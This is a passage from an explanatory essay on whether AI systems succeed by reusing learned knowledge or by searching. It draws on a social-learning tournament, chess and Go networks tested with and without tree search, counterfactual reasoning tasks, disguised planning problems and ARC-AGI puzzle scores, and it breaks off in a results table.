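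The strategies that did best learned almost entirely by copying, although most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and innovation would win. The winner, *discountmachine*, hardly ever innovated. It gave less weight to old information, especially when payoffs changed often, and compared the likely value of learning more with that of using what it had already learned. When the organisers altered it to learn only by innovating, it came last of the ten.

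Copying succeeded even though 53% of Observe moves in the pairwise stage added no new behaviour, mostly because the agent already knew what it saw. Filtering made up for this. Agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so anyone who watched them saw a selection of good behaviours. If payoffs are distributed as in the tournament, with a mean of 10, the best of five newly invented behaviours is worth about 23 on average. A copier can acquire that best behaviour without having to try the other four. Copying did badly in the organisers' simulations where copiers could not benefit from this filtering.

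Copying still depended on a source of new behaviours. The strategies that did best in competition tended to produce lower average earnings when every agent in a population used the same one, and the organisers describe the heavy copiers as parasites on the rest. Populations of pure copiers gained new behaviours only through copying errors, which could give an agent a random behaviour it had not seen. When the organisers removed these errors, those populations could no longer keep their earnings high. In mixed populations, the top two strategies kept their places even without errors, because other agents supplied the inventions.

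The tournament is good evidence that copying can be the best policy for an individual in a group that already contains searchers. It provides little evidence about hard problems. An Innovate move always succeeded and took one round, whereas a real inventor may work for years and find nothing. The set of behaviours was also fixed from the start, so the agents could discover which one was best but could not think of a new one.

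### Children, adults and language models

A 2023 psychology experiment comes closer to testing invention. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik compared how well children, adults and AI models find new uses for familiar objects. In one problem, participants have to draw a circle without a compass, with a choice of a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot works, because its round bottom can be traced.

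According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, children aged three to seven chose an effective object 85% of the time and adults 95%. Five language models ranged from 8% to 75%. The models did much better when asked only which objects go together, and the best came close to the human scores. Yiu concluded that models could summarise conventional wisdom but could not improve on it as a young child can.

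That conclusion was reasonable for the weaker models in 2023, which seem to have followed the association between compass and ruler, but it was already a strong one to draw about a model that chose correctly three times in four. Children have also handled teapots and rulers, while a language model has only read about them, so a gap in scores may reflect missing knowledge of shapes as much as a missing ability to innovate.

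A newer model's success on the same problems would be hard to interpret too. The problems have been public since 2023, so the model may have seen them in training. Even with fresh problems, each answer is at most a new combination of known facts, and a model that knows teapots have round bottoms may pick the right object immediately. The test can show that a solver is not tied to the usual associations, but not whether it searched.

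### Large models as cultural technologies

Gopnik later joined Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans in arguing that large models are cultural technologies. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. They argue that invention comes from people, who act on a changing world, revise their beliefs as evidence arrives, and set themselves new goals, and that without such people there would be nothing worth transmitting.

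They see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't do the same, but in March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from it and that making models larger would not close the gap. In August 2025, in a post excerpted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell granted that the models had improved on various measures but maintained this position. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

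The account explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't settle what the model can do with it. Human engineers also depend on thousands of earlier engineers, and they can still invent. Farrell and colleagues anticipate one version of this objection, noting that even models with a chain of thought usually start from a conversation with a human user. But setting a problem doesn't solve it, and a model that tries several approaches and tests them is doing some of the searching itself. The charge of category error concerns a separate question, which is whether the model has goals of its own.

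### From a population to a single model

The human evidence supports the view that a population can search while most of its members copy. A base model is in some ways like the tournament's heavy copiers. It learns from text that has already been filtered, because people are more likely to publish a recipe that worked than the ten that failed. This helps explain how a system trained to imitate can become so capable. But as models write more of the text that later models learn from, later models will increasingly copy other copiers, and Rogers's result gives a reason to expect the information to become outdated unless someone keeps checking it against the world.

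A population's success at finding new solutions doesn't carry over to a single model that answers once with fixed weights. Such a model has the results of earlier searches, but no others are working alongside it and trying variants of the problem. Developers can make up for this with repeated sampling or, as on some open problems, with teams of agents. Farrell and colleagues suggest "society-like" groups of models that debate and combine their perspectives. The copies then act as the population, so the system as a whole searches even if each copy mostly reuses what it learned.

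That arrangement needs feedback, and these experiments provided plenty of it. The students saw the speed of every wheel, and the simulated agents earned a payoff whenever they used a behaviour. Many new problems don't provide this kind of feedback.

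## Game-playing networks with search switched on and off

In board games, this kind of feedback is exact and takes almost no effort to get, because the rules decide who has won. Researchers can also switch off a program's search while leaving everything it has learned in place, which nobody can do with people. The strength the program loses shows how much the search was contributing.

### How a network guides a search

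A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves. If each player makes two moves, there are 35⁴ = 1,500,625 ways the game can go. With four moves each there are about 2.25 trillion, and a computer checking a million a second would need 26 days. A program therefore has to ignore nearly all of them, and it needs a way to judge the positions where it stops looking.

A policy network is a neural network that takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, which is high for moves that look promising. A value network is a neural network that takes a position and estimates who is likely to win. A program without search can play the move with the highest policy probability.

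Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to build a tree of possible continuations. The program repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position it has not examined.
2. It adds that position to the tree, and the network supplies move probabilities and a value for it.
3. It passes the value back along the path and updates the average for every move on the way, reversing the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

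After hundreds or thousands of repetitions, the program plays the move it has tried most often. In step 1 it always follows the move with the highest total of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* ÷ (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the move's average value so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. *P* is the move's policy probability, *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *N* is the number of times it has visited the position, and *c* sets how much it explores.

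Suppose *c* is 1.5 and *N* is 100. One move has a probability of 0.6, 80 tries and an average value of 0.10, so its total is 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21. A second move has a probability of 0.1, four tries and an average value of 0.05, so its total is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. The program tries the second move next, although its average value is slightly lower, because it has had so few tries. If the program then finds a strong reply for the opponent, the move's average falls and the program tries other moves.

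### The same network with and without search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. The team entered the full program and its bare network in a tournament of Go programs with five seconds per move. The bare network played its most probable move without looking ahead. The full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185 and the bare network 3,055.

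Elo ratings predict results. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 200 points gives about 76%. A gap of 2,130 points gives the bare network one win in roughly 211,000 games. Nobody could check that figure by playing, but it means that the bare network would practically never win.

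The bare network was still a strong player. It rated only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015, so it could expect to win about 37% of games between them. But its strength also came from search. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, and training adjusted the network to match the moves the search favoured. The improved network then guided the next searches. After 29 million games, the bare network had amortised an enormous amount of search.

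That search also led AlphaGo Zero to rediscover standard human sequences of corner moves and later to favour previously unknown variants. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training.

The advantage of search depends on how much a program searches. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small chess network for two and a half days. He then tested it against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, varying how much the network could search and limiting Stockfish's own search.

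| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred searches raised the rating about as much as the next 99,900 did. Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, which is small compared with the early gains. A good policy network apparently leaves a few serious candidate moves in most positions, and a short search is enough to reject the worst of them.

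### Chess without explicit search

A much larger network can reach a high level with hardly any search during play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single machine 8,864 days to produce. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict these estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters.

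In fast games on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2,895 against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles without search, while AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, solved 95.6% with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the network can't have remembered most of the answers and must have learned something that carries over to new positions.

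Against other programs on Lichess, however, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, partly because nobody has tested them at the slow pace of classical tournaments.

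Some of the network's weaknesses arise because its input is only the current board. It can't detect when a move would draw the game by repeating a position for the third time. In an overwhelmingly winning position, it may give several moves an almost 100% chance of winning and drift between plans without finishing the game. The researchers added a rule against repetition. They also let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves once the game was clearly won, so the rating of 2,895 includes a little help from an engine that searches.

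The "searchless" program still searches one move deep, because its network rates each of about 30 legal moves and the program plays the best one. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a search with a newer network, which reached 2,374 when it chose a move in a single pass and 2,466 when it rated the position after every legal move. Deeper search adds much more. In the tests by Ruoss and colleagues, an older network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero scored 2,292 in a single pass, 2,418 when it compared the positions one move ahead, and 2,858 with 400 simulations of tree search. With the 440-point gap between the last two versions, the one without tree search can expect to score about 7% against the one with it.

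All of these networks learned from search. The network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish's evaluations, and Monroe and colleagues trained theirs on games in which Leela had searched before each move. Ruoss and colleagues say that their method needs a strong solver and is unlikely to do much better than that solver. Their network stayed 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its data. This is good evidence that a network can store the results of search in a form that works on new positions, but it does not show how to solve a problem for which no strong solver exists.

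Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve one of Leela's networks through self-play without tree search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. The newly solved puzzles were mostly ones in which the network had already ranked the right move second or third. Training recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest gains on them but lost about 260 rating points in games, which is a reason not to judge playing strength by puzzles alone.

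### Unfamiliar positions

Search also makes programs stronger in ordinary games, so the rating gaps above do not show that new problems need search more than familiar ones do. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this more directly in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move in a single pass, after removing every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour.

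The network learned the rules of movement well. All its moves on familiar test positions were legal, as were 97.2% on positions with extra pieces and 90.2% on artificial boards with as many as four rooks and fifteen knights. The quality of its moves fell much further, matching Stockfish's top move on 56% of familiar positions, 30% of those with extra pieces and 2% of the artificial boards. This measure exaggerates the decline because several moves may be equally good, especially when a player has many extra pieces. On puzzles with only one good move, the network's accuracy was similar with unfamiliar piece sets (67.7%) and familiar ones (70.5%).

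Whole games give a better measure of strength. In Chess960, the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are of little use, but the pieces move as usual. The team played the network against five versions of Stockfish, each weakened by adding noise to its search. The network came third of the six players in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Between the two, its rating relative to each opponent fell by 224 to 253 points. Its expected score against the middle opponent fell from about two-thirds to about one-third.

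The network showed no such loss on Lichess, where it played both people and programs. Its rating was 1,550 in standard chess and 1,571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, and so also play worse when the starting pieces are shuffled, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

This is moderate evidence that search holds up better than stored judgement when a problem becomes less familiar. It isn't stronger because the network and Stockfish differ in much more than search, and because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, which may have brought the pieces back to more normal squares. A more informative test would be to run one network on standard chess and Chess960, with and without tree search, and see whether search adds more in Chess960.

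The team also tried Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network came last, behind even the weakest searching program. But its opponents were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine with the rules of Horde built in, while the network had no information that the goal was different. It may have failed more because it lacked this information than because it lacked search.

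General language models have more trouble following the rules. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% on positions near its training data to 51.7% on positions far from it, even excluding positions where the king was in check.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that answers in a single pass may still consider future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network. The network is a transformer that keeps separate internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could alter what it had computed about one square at a time.

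In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that only recognised promising first moves would have no special use for h4 when choosing the knight move. To test whether Leela's network used h4, the researchers made a slightly changed version of each puzzle in which the original move was no longer good. They ran the network on both versions, then ran it on the original again with the activations for a single square, at a single layer, replaced by those from the changed version.

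Replacing the activations for the square of the player's *next* move, such as h4, at one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the destination of the first move, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

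The team also found a connection that often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. They set this connection, one of about 1.5 million similar ones, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Finally, they trained a simple program to read the player's next move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

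Together these results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. Jenner and colleagues caution that look-ahead may be much rarer in ordinary play, because they studied only 22,500 of an initial 900,000 puzzles, chosen because Leela's network solved them and a weaker network did not. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compared several lines, which would count as search.

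Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that question using 609 puzzles that had an alternative line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to the player's fourth, although the results varied greatly with the type of position. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar behavior in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where a trained agent forms internal plans that affect its actions. The agent plans in a way that resembles a search from both ends of the problem, though nobody had built a planner into it.

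A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Most of the solutions involved giving up a piece, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. Its learned preference for safe moves is useful in most games, but here it led the network to reject a move it had correctly calculated. When the researchers adjusted the network's activations to make it less cautious, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The explicit search used in Leela's training picked the right move in 99.4% of them.

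Comparing a bare network with a full program is therefore an imperfect way to separate reuse from search. Turning off tree search leaves any search inside the network running, so a bare network's success on a new position may not come from reused knowledge alone.

### What known rules leave untested

These games suit search unusually well. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero the legal moves in every position, the exact result of each move and a method for scoring finished games. Its search therefore didn't require inventing new kinds of moves, and it never followed an impossible line of play.

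An engineer or scientist usually has to predict what an action will do, and errors build up over a long plan. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 50-step plan has only about a 60% chance of containing no errors. Searching deeper then helps less than it does in chess, and it may favour plans that look good only because a prediction was wrong. Experiments can correct the predictions, but they are far slower and more expensive than simulated moves.

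Known rules also favour reuse. They allowed Stockfish to rate billions of possible moves for a network to learn from, whereas a researcher with an unsolved problem has no comparable supply of answers. Chess and Go therefore test both approaches on new positions under fully known rules, unlike games whose rules the player has to discover.

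## Familiar tasks with changed assumptions

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 11 tasks that models could already do, but changed one assumption in each, much as Chess960 shuffles the starting position in chess. The general method still worked, but the usual answers were wrong. A model that has learned the general method should do about as well on these counterfactual variants as on the original tasks, while one whose method fits only the usual version should do worse.

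Addition is the simplest example. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. A solver that gives the same answer in base 9 is wrong, because 89 is not a base-9 number: base 9 has no digit 9. The second column from the right counts nines instead of tens, so when the units, 7 and 2, make nine, we write 0 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The answer is 100.

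### Eleven tasks in two versions

A wrong answer may only mean that the model overlooked the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check to each task, an easier question whose answer depends on the changed assumption. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 30 follows 28.

They tested four models, and GPT-4 generally did best. The table gives some of its scores when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. These scores are historical, since they come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

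| Task | Changed assumption | Usual version | Altered version | Check on altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program does | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Directions shuffled | 98.0% | 13.0% | 100% |
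| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 did worse on every altered task but still beat chance on most of them, so it had learned something that carried over. Chess is a doubtful case because half the openings were legal, so guessing would have scored 50%.

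The scores also depended on how common the altered version was. GPT-4 got 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use. It got 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. On guitar chords it scored 42.5% with standard tuning, 25.8% with a popular alternative and 10.0% with the tuning furthest from standard.

### Why the scores fell

GPT-4 probably had a method of adding that worked well in base 10 and badly in other bases, which is still reuse, but of a narrow kind. When Wu and colleagues moved from two-digit to four-digit numbers, its accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, but from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They take the slow decline in base 10 as a sign that the model had memorised answers. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so it is unlikely to have memorised most of their sums.

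The usual rule can also interfere with the new one. When Wu and colleagues asked for code that drew a house upside down, GPT-4 passed the comprehension check by moving a test line to the correct edge of the picture, but its code drew the house the right way up. In the logic task, models were more often right when the correct verdict on a conclusion matched what they treated as true in the real world.

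Some variants take more work. A musician who has to name the seventh note of a tune in an unfamiliar key may recall the tune in its usual key and then shift the note, which adds a step. GPT-4's accuracy on such questions fell from 64.3% to 44.9%, and Wu and colleagues accept that the extra step could account for some of the drop. They also note that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average.

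Extra work can't be the main reason accuracy in addition fell, however. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. In base 8, a single example raised it from 60.2% to 97.3%. The sums were as long as before, so GPT-4 could evidently do most of them once it had seen how. The improvement did not require search, because the examples supplied the method.

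Misread instructions explain little of GPT-4's decline, since it passed at least 90% of the checks in the table. They may explain much more of the decline in weaker models. GPT-3.5 fell from 54.0% to 10.6% on the programming task, where it passed only 25.9% of the checks.

Wu and colleagues did not test any people, but they suspect that people would also do worse on such variants under time pressure and would recover given enough time to think.

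### Analogies in shuffled alphabets

Studies of letter puzzles, though disputed, offer the missing comparison with people. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, most people say that *i j k l* should change to *i j k m*. For *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles of this type to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle, and the psychologists concluded that it could reason by analogy.

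Critics replied that the training data might contain many similar puzzles. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore wrote versions with invented alphabets and tested 263 people and three GPT models on them. Some alphabets had between two and 20 letters out of place, and others used symbols instead of letters. The models saw the new alphabet printed above each puzzle.

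People coped with an unfamiliar alphabet only when the rest of the puzzle was easy. On the simplest puzzles, they averaged 75% across all the alphabets, and their accuracy hardly changed between them. GPT-4 averaged 45% and did much worse with the altered alphabets than with the normal one. Other puzzles added complications, such as reversing the order of the letters. With one complication, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 27%, and people also did much worse when symbols replaced the letters. With three complications, both did badly with every alphabet.

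The people also had more opportunity to search. Lewis and Mitchell expected them to spend 20 to 30 minutes on 14 puzzles and two attention checks, or one to two minutes per item. That is long enough to think of a rule, find that it doesn't fit and try another. The models had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning, and Lewis and Mitchell left tests of reasoning models for later work. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from the extra time.

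Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered a different explanation, that GPT-4 was failing at counting. One of their alphabets begins *x y l k w b f z t*. To change *k w b f* in the same way that *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*, the solver has to notice that *v* is the 16th letter of this alphabet and *m* the 18th, and then move two places on from *f*, the seventh letter, to *t*, the ninth. Someone who understands the analogy will still get it wrong if they miscount.

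Webb and colleagues tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. Its accuracy rose from 21.7% to about the level of the human participants. The same system scored 22.5% when told not to use code, so the improvement came from the code. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also helped, but less. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, they report that GPT-4 did equally well with a new alphabet they had invented, which makes contamination an unlikely explanation.

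The preprint's sample was small, with 120 puzzles for the version that could run code. On one type of puzzle, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong. In those nine, it did not use code to measure the gap between letters and assumed the gap was one when it was two.

This is strong evidence that counting caused most of the trouble with shuffled alphabets, but it doesn't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They gave people and models grids of numbers with one entry missing. GPT-4 scored 81% when the gap was always in the bottom right corner and 48% when it could be anywhere, although it could correctly locate the gap. People scored 72% and 77% respectively. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference for people or GPT-4. GPT-4 seems to have depended on the usual layout of these puzzles, a problem unrelated to finding positions in an alphabet.

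A critic could also say that the code turned an unfamiliar letter puzzle into a familiar number puzzle, so GPT-4 still relied on what it knew. Webb and colleagues largely agree, but reply that people also solve new problems by mapping them onto ones they understand. Running code can involve search, but here the code only looked up the positions of letters and didn't test candidate answers. A system can therefore improve greatly on an unfamiliar task by gaining a missing skill, so a gain from running code isn't necessarily evidence of search.

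### Planning with disguised names

Planning problems leave more room for search, because the solver has to find a whole sequence of actions. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a robot hand moves one block at a time until the blocks form the required stacks. The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block is on the table with nothing on top.

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the names changed. In the wording reproduced in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), picking up a block becomes "Attack", which requires "Province" (the block is clear), "Planet" (the block is on the table) and "Harmony" (the hand is empty). Every plan that works in one version works in the other once the names are translated. Another version replaces the names with random strings.

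Early language models failed almost every Mystery problem. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 solved none of 600 and a version trained to follow instructions solved seven. On *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 Mystery problems and 12 of 600 with random names. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did far better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of Mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random names.

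GPT-4 and o1-preview both did worse with random strings than with misleading words like "Attack". Random strings have no misleading associations, so losing helpful names apparently hurt performance more than being given misleading ones. The comparison is imperfect because the Mystery wording was already public and may have been in o1-preview's training data, and the random version also used a different prompt format.

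These problems had at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder ones and compared the models with programs known to search. A classical planner explores the situations it can reach through legal actions, usually guided by an estimate of how far each one is from the goal. It does not use the meanings of names, so disguising them does not affect it.

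Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem. The researchers updated the results below in 2026.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
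| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition, but a few years earlier GPT-3.5 would have solved none. Disguising the names also does less harm than it did. It reduced the number of problems solved by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results overturn the conclusion, reasonable in 2023, that language models can plan only when the names are familiar. Planners like Scorpion Maidu still use far less computing power. They often need only seconds on a single processor, while the models need large clusters of chips.

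Recognising the original problems explains little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the disguised versions. Its written reasoning showed that it regularly recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure alone. For example, it identified Sokoban from the pushing of boxes around a grid. It never recognised the other four. If its success depended on remembering the originals, disguise should have lowered its score much more on the types it didn't recognise. But it solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the recognised types and from 141 to 134 on the others.

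It may still have reused general methods. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, a well-known method that always works and doesn't require comparing plans. The models did best in two types of problem with repetitive action patterns, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of 90 with ordinary names and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner is permanently stuck, Scorpion Maidu solved 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15.

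That contrast suggests that the models rely more on recipes and the planners more on search, but Miconic doesn't fit this pattern. Its problems involve carrying passengers in a lift, and a simple recipe is to take them one at a time. Yet Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 36. Some of the plans are very long, so the model may have known what to do and made a mistake along the way.

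A more recent experiment also points to mistakes in applying the rules. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave 40 small Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, and replaced the names with meaningless ones a quarter at a time. The model solved 27 problems with ordinary names, then 25, 19 and 15 as more names were replaced, and 16 when all of them were. With so few problems, the differences between steps mean little, but the overall decline is probably real. Debnath and colleagues found that the additional failures came from badly written or impossible actions, rather than from valid actions that didn't reach the goal.

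### Applying a stated rule

In most of these experiments, the instructions state what has changed. A solver told to add in base 9 has to apply a known method with a different number, and doesn't have to compare candidate answers. It may fail because its method is too narrow, it makes a slip or it falls back on habit, so failure is weak evidence that the task needed search. Success shows that its skill extends beyond the usual case, which is good evidence against simple recall but little evidence of how it found the answer.

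The letter puzzles require somewhat more, because the solver has to work out the change from one example. But the designers used only six basic kinds of change, such as sorting the letters or removing a repeated one, and a solver may recognise the right one immediately.

Disguised planning problems come closest to testing search, since the instructions give the legal actions but not the plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It could have been trying more plans, but a disguised problem needs exactly the same plan as the original, so the extra reasoning may have gone into keeping track of meaningless names and rechecking the rules. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* found that the length of o1-preview's reasoning on ordinary Blocksworld problems did not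 track how many situations a search would have to examine. A model that searched systematically in its hidden reasoning should have written more on the problems that needed more search.

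## Static puzzles with unseen rules: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Most of the altered tasks stated their new rule, but Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles don't state theirs. He published the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run contests on the puzzles, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025.

### A few examples and one hidden rule

Each puzzle usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to produce the matching output grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the solver gets two attempts.

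Language models usually receive the grids as digits that stand for colours. Here is a tiny made-up puzzle in that form, with 0 as the empty background:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test

2 0 0              8 8 8              9 0 0
4 4 0   ->  7      1 0 0   ->  8      3 3 3   ->  ?
7 7 7              5 5 0              6 6 0
```

The rule is to output the colour of the longest bar, so the answer is 3. The second example is needed because the first also fits the rule "copy the colour of the bottom row".

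The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world. They assume only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object, simple counting and basic geometry, which children acquire before about age four (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC Prize 2024*). Every puzzle follows a different logic, so nobody can prepare for a particular one.

ARC-AGI therefore tests new rules built entirely from familiar concepts. The solver already knows what a bar is and what "longest" means, but must work out which of the many possible rules applies. Unlike a scientist working on an open problem, the solver also knows in advance that a fairly simple rule exists and that the examples are enough to find it.

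ARC-AGI-2 has more new combinations of rules than ARC-AGI-1. In one puzzle described in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the solver must crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. In another, shapes stack up on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outline. Some puzzles define their own symbols. In one, rectangles with holes show which colour to give other shapes with the same number of holes. The designers compared the puzzles by eye and removed one of any two that a single program would probably solve.

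The Foundation keeps some puzzles hidden to guard against contamination. Contest programs run offline on a fully private set. Commercial models run on their developers' servers, so the Foundation tests them on a "semi-private" set. It does not publish this set, but each test sends the puzzles to those servers.

Two people who tried the 100 private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation paid 407 members of the public to solve puzzles in a conference room, with a $5 bonus for each success. The average participant solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted, and neither technical experience nor mathematical background made a clear difference. The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 means only that at least two people solved each puzzle. The designers dropped the puzzles that failed this test, so the score doesn't measure how well any one person would do.

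### From 20% to 98.5%

The scores below come from the two reports already named, the Foundation's year-end review (ARC Prize, 2025) and its current leaderboard (ARC Prize, *Results*). They are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 and 2024 contest programs were tested on private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, GPT-3 on public ones, and the other models on semi-private ones.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
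|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winning contest program (brute-force search) | 20% | 1.6% (in 2025) |
| 2020 | GPT-3, answering directly | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, answering directly | 5% | – |
| Late 2024 | Best contest program | 55.5% | – |
| Spring 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
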